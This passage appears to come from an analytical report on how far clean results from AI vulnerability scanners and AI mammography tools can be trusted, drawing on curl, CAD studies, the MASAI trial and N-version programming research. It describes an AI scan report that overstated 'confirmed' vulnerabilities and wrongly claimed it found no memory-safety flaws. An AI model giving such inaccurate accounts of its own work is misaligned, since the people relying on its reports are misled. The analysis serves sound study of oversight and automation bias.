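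Governments have had similar successes. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK's cyber coordination centre ran internal hackathons with frontier models, which found more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, and that staff then patched them. Attackers can no longer use those flaws, which is a clear benefit, but the count does not show how many others the models missed. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, built specialised AI agents from publicly available models and found that they "consistently" identified real, exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade applications, but it gave no counts.

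Some figures resemble recall but don't measure it. CERT-EU notes that AISLE's system discovered "12 of 12" vulnerabilities in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The twelve were the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced that month, so the denominator excludes any flaws that nobody had found. The result was still impressive because the code had been heavily audited.

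### What happened at curl

The best public record of AI scanning comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, installed perhaps thirty billion times in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described both worthless and useful AI-generated vulnerability reports.

During 2025 people sent the curl project so many AI-written junk reports that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. Within weeks, the quality of the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, found that about 15–16% of reports since March had described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI junk began. Nearly all the reports still involved AI. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

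On 6 May the curl team received a report from a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking the team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the other four were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous 8 to 10 months.

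The Mythos report also said the scan found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let a program misuse its memory. It listed HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, among the areas covered. At the time, curl's HTTP/2 code contained at least one such flaw. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* describes a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. This flaw was in every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0, which was released in late June. A second flaw, described in curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, affected versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, the current release when the report arrived. Both were of low severity. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding the second.

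The scan missed other vulnerabilities too. By 12 June the team had 18 waiting to be announced with the next release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of that date. If between 10 and 18 of them were in the code that Mythos read, the scan's recall was between 6% and 10%. This estimate is crude because some of the flaws may have been introduced after the scan and others are surely still undiscovered. The later discoveries suggest that the scan missed many vulnerabilities that other people with AI tools could find, whereas Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos could have found.

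Anthropic then set up a free service, OSS-Scanner, which checks open-source projects and supplies files that reproduce each fault. In September an Anthropic researcher used it to find curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. It could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of somebody uploading a file, though Stenberg thought a crash much likelier. In November the service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdict:

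| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of these reports, 91% described a real fault and 11% described a vulnerability. Both figures are measures of precision, and a vendor can honestly advertise the higher one. Triggering a fault by running the code does not prove that it is a vulnerability, because an attacker might gain nothing from it in practice. The 11% would have been higher if the curl team had not recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The "completely wrong" report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

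Even good reports take up maintainers' time. By late May the project was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. The maintainers refused vulnerability reports throughout July and used some of the time to review proposed changes to the code and work on parts they had neglected. The reports had left less time for the ordinary work through which people find other faults, which would lower *k*, the share of remaining faults that people still catch. In October the team made all but the most serious reports public, partly in the hope that outsiders would help.

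### If the scan runs again

A language model may act differently each time it attempts the same task. Epoch AI notes that Mythos completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts. Scanning code is a different task, but it also involves many choices about where to look and what to try, so its results will probably vary too.

Published scores may not show this variation. Some benchmarks count only a model's first attempt, while others count a success if any of several attempts works. OpenAI has reported results on its simulated networks based on 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in only one attempt in ten has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. If a company buys the model because of the 81% score but scans each release only once, each scan has a 10% chance of success.

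Repeated scans can help if the company keeps all the findings. Suppose a scan has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, and each run is independent. Three runs have a 66% chance of finding it at least once, and ten runs have a 97% chance. But the variation between runs also lets a company repeat the scan until it gets a clean report to file. If that flaw is the only one the tool could find, each run has a 70% chance of coming back clean. A regulator would need to see the results of every run to notice.

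Changing the software around the model can also affect results. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in tests by the security vendor Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 was in the middle of the ranking when it worked through one coding program and achieved the best security score so far when it worked through another. Those tests measured writing code rather than scanning it, but a scanner also consists of a model and the program that directs it. A rule or certificate that names only the model therefore doesn't fully specify the tool.

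### Faults that do not crash

Suppose a broker's website shows each client's statement at an address that ends in the account number, and a client who changes the number can read somebody else's statement. The program does not crash, and the statement it returns is valid. To prove the fault, an agent needs two test accounts and the rule that clients must not see each other's statements.

Language models have an advantage over conventional analysers here, because they can sometimes infer what a program is supposed to do from its comments and manuals. Stenberg says AI tools detect where code does not do what its comments describe or departs from the rules of an internet protocol. CERT-EU's agents also test running applications, which makes an experiment with two accounts possible.

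Some benchmarks measure such faults by their consequences. CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications, and an agent succeeds if it achieves one of eight results, such as reading private files or gaining extra privileges. CERT-EU reports that the best score rose from 13% to 90% in less than a year. But all 40 applications have a known exploitable flaw, so the benchmark does not measure how reliably an agent would notice a missing permission check in a program not known to have a flaw.

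The clearest recall figures come from tests on planted faults that an input can trigger, and they may greatly overstate recall for mistakes in a program's design. A clean scan of payroll software could be good evidence that a malformed file won't crash it, but poor evidence that junior staff can't look up the directors' salaries.

### Developers who write code with AI

An AI tool can also affect how secure people believe their code to be. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an OpenAI coding model. Those with the model wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. Participants who trusted the model less and took more care over their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities.

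That model is primitive by today's standards, and the experiment tested help with writing code, not a scan of finished code. Its results therefore don't indicate how large any effect would be in 2026. They do show that help alone can make a person falsely confident, even without a clean report or official approval.

Current models write a lot of insecure code when nobody mentions security. Endor Labs tests them on real programming tasks in code that once needed a security fix, without telling them about the vulnerability. Haynes (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1's code worked in 87.2% of the tasks and was secure in 37.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 82.1% and 34.1%. Endor Labs sells products that address this problem, and it chose tasks where security mistakes were likely, so the share of secure code is probably higher in everyday work. But a developer who checks only whether the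 code works would often accept insecure code.

A separate review could catch many of these mistakes, since models are much better at finding flaws when asked to look for them. Curl uses AI tools alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes, and Stenberg believes the code would be worse without the tools. Curl's experience cannot show whether a clean AI review makes human reviewers less thorough, because every change can get both kinds of review.

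### What a clean AI scan shows

For engineers who find 70% of flaws on their own, the result of the break-even test depends heavily on which published figure is used for the AI scanner. The table assumes that the engineers fix everything the tool finds, except in the row for the AI Cyber Challenge, which uses the share of flaws the systems patched.

| Evidence | *r* | Share of remaining flaws people must catch |
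|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Aardvark on seeded projects (CERT-EU) | 92% | 0% |
| AI Cyber Challenge, seven systems combined (DARPA) | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-5 on flaws that GPT-4.1 had found (CyberGym) | 57% | 30% |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox 148 (estimated from Anthropic) | at most 9% | at least 67% |
| Mythos on curl in May 2026 (estimated from Stenberg) | 6–10% | 67–68% |

Aardvark is an earlier version of OpenAI's Codex Security. The GPT-5 figure comes from a search of 431 open-source projects in which GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Although GPT-5 is the stronger model, it missed three of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found. Seven is a very small sample, however.

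Engineers could stop looking for flaws if a tool performed at Aardvark's figure, and the software would still be safer than before, but at the figures for Firefox and curl they would have to search almost as thoroughly as they did without the tool. The difference is largely due to the code. The planted faults were new, so no earlier tool had removed the easy ones, whereas Firefox and curl have been tested for years and their remaining flaws are those that earlier checks missed. A scanner's recall therefore depends partly on the program it scans, and a vendor's 92% may not apply to a bank's oldest and most heavily tested system.

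A clean result is also much stronger evidence for some programs than for others. If a program has three flaws and the tool has an independent 92% chance of finding each, it will miss all three in only about one in 2,000 scans. If a program has 18 flaws and the tool has a 6% chance of finding each, about a third of scans will find none. In practice, misses are correlated, so the first calculation is too favourable to the tool, especially if all three flaws are permission errors that never cause a crash.

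If a strong agent scans ordinary business software for the first time and finds nothing, and logs show that the scan ran properly, that is probably good evidence that the software has few flaws of the kinds the agent can trigger. The hundredth clean scan of the same code with the same tool adds very little evidence. A company that scans every night will mostly be adding these repeat scans to its compliance file, so the size of the file is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is.

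## Computer-aided reading of mammograms

Many breast cancers that a radiologist overlooks are found within a few years, when the woman notices a lump or has her next mammogram (a breast X-ray). Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can work out how many cancers a group of radiologists missed. Doing the same for software flaws is almost impossible. Researchers can also compare radiologists who had a computer's help with those who did not. These comparisons are some of the best evidence on whether a tool leads people to miss faults they would have caught without it.

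### How an extra fee spread CAD

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram and marks areas that look suspicious, such as specks of calcium. The radiologist is meant to read the mammogram without the software's marks first, then look at the marks and reconsider the mammogram. A radiologist who follows this procedure should lose nothing when the software fails to mark a cancer, because the unaided reading comes first. *k* in the break-even test should therefore not fall.

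The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998 after promising results on selected sets of mammograms. No law required American clinics to use it, but Congress then required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. Use "skyrocketed after Congress mandated coverage in 2000", according to Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, in Health Imaging's *AIM*. NEJM Clinician reports that in a study of 160,000 women on Medicare, the share of screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% to 60.5% between 2001 and 2006. By 2008, the share across Medicare was 74%.

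Medicare paid a supplement of roughly $7 per woman and many private insurers paid over $20 by 2015, which added up to more than $400 million a year. Payment did not depend on what the procedure achieved. In *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger 2010), Fenton explains that the fee was meant to compensate radiologists for looking at the marks and then reconsidering the film. An insurer could see from the bill that a clinic had run the software, but not whether the radiologist had looked again carefully.

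The timing strongly suggests that the fee had more than a small effect on the decision to use CAD, although some radiologists doubted this. The fee was probably not the only influence, because digital mammography spread in the same years and made the software easier to run.

### Good results in the laboratory

Early tests gave clinics reason to expect CAD to work. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. Of these, 31 were earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32% without it. They would also have called back 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%.

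The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, but it also marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women. A radiologist in that test could take each mark seriously, since about a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, about one woman in 200 does. A radiologist in an American clinic saw nearly 2,000 marks on something else for every mark on a cancer, and had to dismiss almost all of them to avoid calling back most of the women.

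### What happened in American clinics

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, published an evaluation of computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during that time, all using the same product.

After those seven clinics adopted CAD, their false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% of women without cancer, and the number of biopsies rose by about a fifth. Precision fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, so the clinics called back about 31 women for each one who had cancer, up from 24. Sensitivity (the medical name for recall) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the rise could easily have been chance, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers also combined sensitivity and false alarms into one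 measure of accuracy, the probability that a reader ranks a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. It was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it.

The clinics found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 women as before, but the types seemed to change. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. The change is plausible because the software was good at marking calcium specks, which are often a sign of that condition. A tool can draw people's attention to the faults it finds most easily, even if those are not the ones that matter most.

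A before-and-after comparison of seven clinics cannot exclude other causes. A larger follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. After those 25 centres adopted it, their false-alarm rate rose only from 8.1% to 8.6% and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. On these figures, CAD was still not worth buying, but it did much less harm than the first study suggested.

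In 2015 the consortium published a third study, of digital mammograms only. It compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 clinics. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, not a significant difference. The false-alarm rates were nearly identical, and radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain them.

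The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. They caught 89.6% of cancers without the software and 83.3% with it, so they missed about 60% more cancers when using it. Because the same radiologists read both sets, differences between radiologists can't explain the gap. But clinics did not assign mammograms to CAD at random, and they may have used it more for difficult cases. The researchers advised caution because this was one subgroup and the confidence interval only just excluded no effect.

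Despite this, clinics kept using CAD. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of clinics with digital equipment used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016. Medicare paid extra for CAD for about 15 years, until 2017, when it included CAD in the standard fee for a mammogram and clinics began to earn the same whether or not they used the software. The ASCO Post describes a study of Medicare patients in which CAD cost Medicare about $279 million, of which $163 million was the extra payment for using it. Most of the rest paid for follow-up tests and for treating ductal carcinoma in situ.

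Measuring the effect took so long partly because cancer is rare among screened women. The 2007 researchers estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to detect a change in sensitivity reliably. By the time anyone had that much data, most clinics had bought the software. A regulator that requires AI scanning today could easily put it into wide use before anyone can measure its effect, because serious flaws in a well-tested system are also rare.

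### Following a wrong alarm

The clinic studies measured results but didn't show how radiologists made their decisions. Experimenters can get closer to showing this by controlling the advice radiologists receive. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. They had to assign each mammogram to a category on a standard scale from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The system's suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

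| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger.

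The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic. The radiologists never read the mammograms unaided, so nobody knows how many they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that a system wrong in 12 cases out of 40 is far less accurate than those in clinical use, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. Rare errors might do less harm in total, though radiologists might also be less alert to them.

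Very experienced readers can sometimes resist a false alarm entirely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. A mark points to a particular spot, so an expert can check it and see that nothing is wrong there.

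### Trusting a wrong silence

If the software marks nothing, the radiologist has no spot to check. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

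False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% when they read alone. The tool marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, so many of its marks came with a low score, which may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did with the tool.

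Cameras recorded where the readers looked. They fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That is a small drop for such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer, seen that the tool had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. If so, telling them to look harder would not have helped much.

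The AI in this test missed 14 of 40 cancers (35%) because the researchers chose cases to include many of its errors. A tool that missed fewer cancers would do less harm. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers a tool misses. If it misses 10% of cancers, the loss across all cancers is 3.2 points, and the tool must raise readers' sensitivity on the other 90% by about 3.6 points to offset it. If it misses 35%, the loss is 11.2 points and the required improvement on the rest is about 17 points. These figures are rough because they rest on only ten readers.

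In 2006, Taplin and colleagues found evidence of the same effect with old CAD software. Radiologists were less likely to judge a visible abnormality suspicious if the software had not marked it, at least when the abnormality contained no calcium. Strictly following the intended procedure should have prevented this, but busy radiologists may not always do so.

A tool can also make radiologists more confident without changing their reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

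### Losing skill

Radiologists who trust an AI tool when it flags nothing may read mammograms as well as they did before once the tool is switched off. Loss of skill is a separate problem because it would remain after the tool was gone. Most of the direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

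In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, and the difference remained after adjustment for other factors. But Sánchez notes that the study did not assign procedures at random, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

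A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and the adjusted figures showed no lasting gain or loss after it was removed.

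The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish figures included adenomas of any size, so a decline in finding the smallest growths might not appear in the Norwegian figures. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few procedures in the last phase. The Polish doctors did some procedures without AI during a period when they also had access to it, so they may have been temporarily less vigilant without losing any skill. Lasting loss of skill is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

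If readers' unaided skills do decline, that would undermine the usual fallback for a faulty tool, which is to let people take over. It would also make the tool look better over time, because the unaided readers in any new comparison would be worse than those of ten years earlier.

### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested modern AI in a national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

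The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. This outcome suits a test of assurance because readers who trusted the AI too much when it flagged nothing would miss more of these cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed.

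Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez cites.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without tool | Sensitivity with tool | False-alarm rate without tool | False-alarm rate with tool |
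|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US clinics before and after CAD (2007) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| US digital mammograms (2015) | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| The same 107 US radiologists (2015) | 89.6% | 83.3% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| MASAI, Sweden (2026) | 73.8% | 80.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the American studies counted cancers that appeared within one year and the Swedish study used a longer period. Swedish radiologists also call back far fewer women than American radiologists do.

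The AI group had about 6.4 cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 75 more detected cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have been dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have done any harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so its results don't show how many there were of each. It is encouraging that the gain was in invasive cancers, since the additional cancers associated with old CAD were mostly the less dangerous kind.

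### Why the Swedish result was better

Some of the trial's radiologists probably showed automation bias, overlooking cancers because the AI gave a low score. The 80.5% figure already reflects any such misses, and radiologists using the AI still did better than two radiologists without it.

The software was much better than old CAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program used in MASAI correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which human readers had missed. A later update mainly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version from the trial with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their top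 score to about 45% of interval cancers.

The researchers also changed how radiologists worked with the tool. American clinics added marks to a single radiologist's reading and changed nothing else. In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the AI scored as high-risk, so a cancer with a low score got one reader where it would previously have had two. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had picked it out. This removes the wrong-silence problem from the first reading, because radiologists who don't see the AI's marks can't be reassured by a missing one.

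Even old software could be useful if the workflow changed. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial with 31,057 women in which one reader with CAD found almost as many cancers as two readers without it. That result mattered in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. It provided little evidence about American clinics that used CAD without dropping a second reader. About three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms were already read with CAD in 2008.

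Sweden had results from a randomised trial before AI became the norm there, and could have rejected the tool if interval cancers had risen. But the trial covered only one country and one AI system. Other programmes should run their own tests, as Britain's experience with Google's mammography AI shows. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms. When 12 sites ran it on 9,266 new cases without letting it influence care, the researchers had to reset its threshold for flagging cases because the new images differed from the old ones.

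### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard or reverse its output.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, so awareness alone does not seem to be enough to prevent this. The limited evidence on training is also discouraging. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half could consult a language model whose answers contained deliberate errors in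 three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose model had not been altered. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

Dratsch has suggested other remedies, including showing how probable each output is and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society. Showing probabilities may help radiologists judge the tool's marks, but it does little to help them find cancers the tool misses if the tool displays nothing below its threshold, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The right to override the tool has the same weakness, since it lets radiologists reject a wrong mark but doesn't help them notice a cancer the tool left unmarked.

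A hospital could meet Article 14 more convincingly by measuring what its readers do. An editorial on the eye-tracking study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good AI may not notice when a software update makes it worse, and recommends regular local audits. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the AI and testing how well they perform without it, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that these measures work. A screening programme could, for example, have radiologists read one mammogram in fifty before seeing the AI's result. If they began to miss more cancers on those, the programme would know that its readers were getting worse, and it would still have a current figure for how well they perform without AI.

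## Whether separate checkers miss the same faults

A second checker is useful only if it catches some of the faults that the first one misses. Two scanners that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. The card industry's scanners were far from independent, since all of them missed the same seven faults in the researchers' mock shop. Engineers of safety-critical software had met the same problem decades earlier, when some of them hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program.

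### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program. The system runs all the versions at once and follows the majority, so one team's mistake does no harm unless other teams' programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

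Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

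Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect about 127 inputs with two or more failures and less than one with three or more. There were 704 inputs with three or more. The count of 1,255 was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so chance cannot explain it.

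Some of the programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Because of this, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Programs written far apart also failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those inputs.

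A second program would still have been very useful. According to the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 1.8% of the time, although that is 26 times the average failure rate. The 1.8% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of a second program, because one poor program produced half of all the failures, mostly on inputs that the others handled correctly. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one in a million.

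### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, had suggested that combining untested versions of a program could cut costs and increase reliability. He and several former students argued that the experiment had used a small problem, casual methods and too little testing. They said their own projects were more disciplined and had found few shared faults.

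In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA group had found one pair of identical mistakes in the code among 82 faults, but had not tested whether the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting only identical mistakes understates how often programs fail together. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then repeated the test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

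Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics were right that Knight and Leveson's programs were small, but the critics' own programs were small too, and Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for the particular problem they studied. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

Their reply also describes a 64-page UCLA specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. If regulators specified in detail how an AI scanner must search, competing scanners could likewise become more alike.

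Testing whether checkers fail independently becomes impractical when the claimed failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. A bank would face a milder form of the problem if it claimed that two scanners, each missing 1% of flaws, would both miss only 0.01%. It would need tens of thousands of known flaws to check this.

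### Why misses cluster

Two checkers can miss the same faults even if they have never communicated and have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this can happen simply because some cases are harder than others. If one checker misses a fault, the fault is probably a hard one, so the next checker is more likely to miss it too.

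Let *m* be the chance that a checker misses a particular fault. Two checkers who work separately both miss that fault with a chance of *m*². Over all faults, the share that both miss is the average of *m*², and

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

Assuming independence gives only the first term on the right. The variance is zero if every fault is equally hard to detect and positive otherwise, so when difficulty varies, multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both checkers miss the same fault.

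Suppose half the faults are easy, with a miss rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 38%. The average is 20%.

| Checkers | Easy faults missed by all | Hard faults missed by all | All faults | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 0.04% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 4% |
| Three | 0.001% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

The second checker finds 80% of faults overall but only 64% of those the first one missed. In the break-even test, *k* would therefore be 0.64 instead of 0.8, even though the second checker is as skilled and careful as the first. Nearly all the faults that both miss are hard ones, so a third checker helps even less.

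When failures are rare, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of using several. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which every programmer would handle 99% of inputs correctly and a few would fail on each of the rest. A vote among five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, rather than the five needed with independent failures.

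They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse if most programmers fail on some inputs. This matters to a company that runs several scanners but investigates only the flaws that most of them report, to avoid false alarms. Suppose each scanner has a 40% chance of finding a hard flaw. The majority reports it 35% of the time with three scanners and only 32% with five. If the company investigates every alarm, the chance of finding the flaw rises to 78% with three scanners and 92% with five, but its engineers must also deal with every scanner's false alarms.

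### Checkers that work differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and considered teams that deliberately use different methods. Faults that are hard for one method to catch may be easy for another, so in theory two methods can miss fewer of the same faults than they would if their misses were independent. In the example above, suppose a second method misses 38% of the faults that were easy for the first and 2% of those that were hard. Each method still misses 20% overall, but both miss only about 0.8% (0.02 × 0.38), well below the 4% expected under independence.

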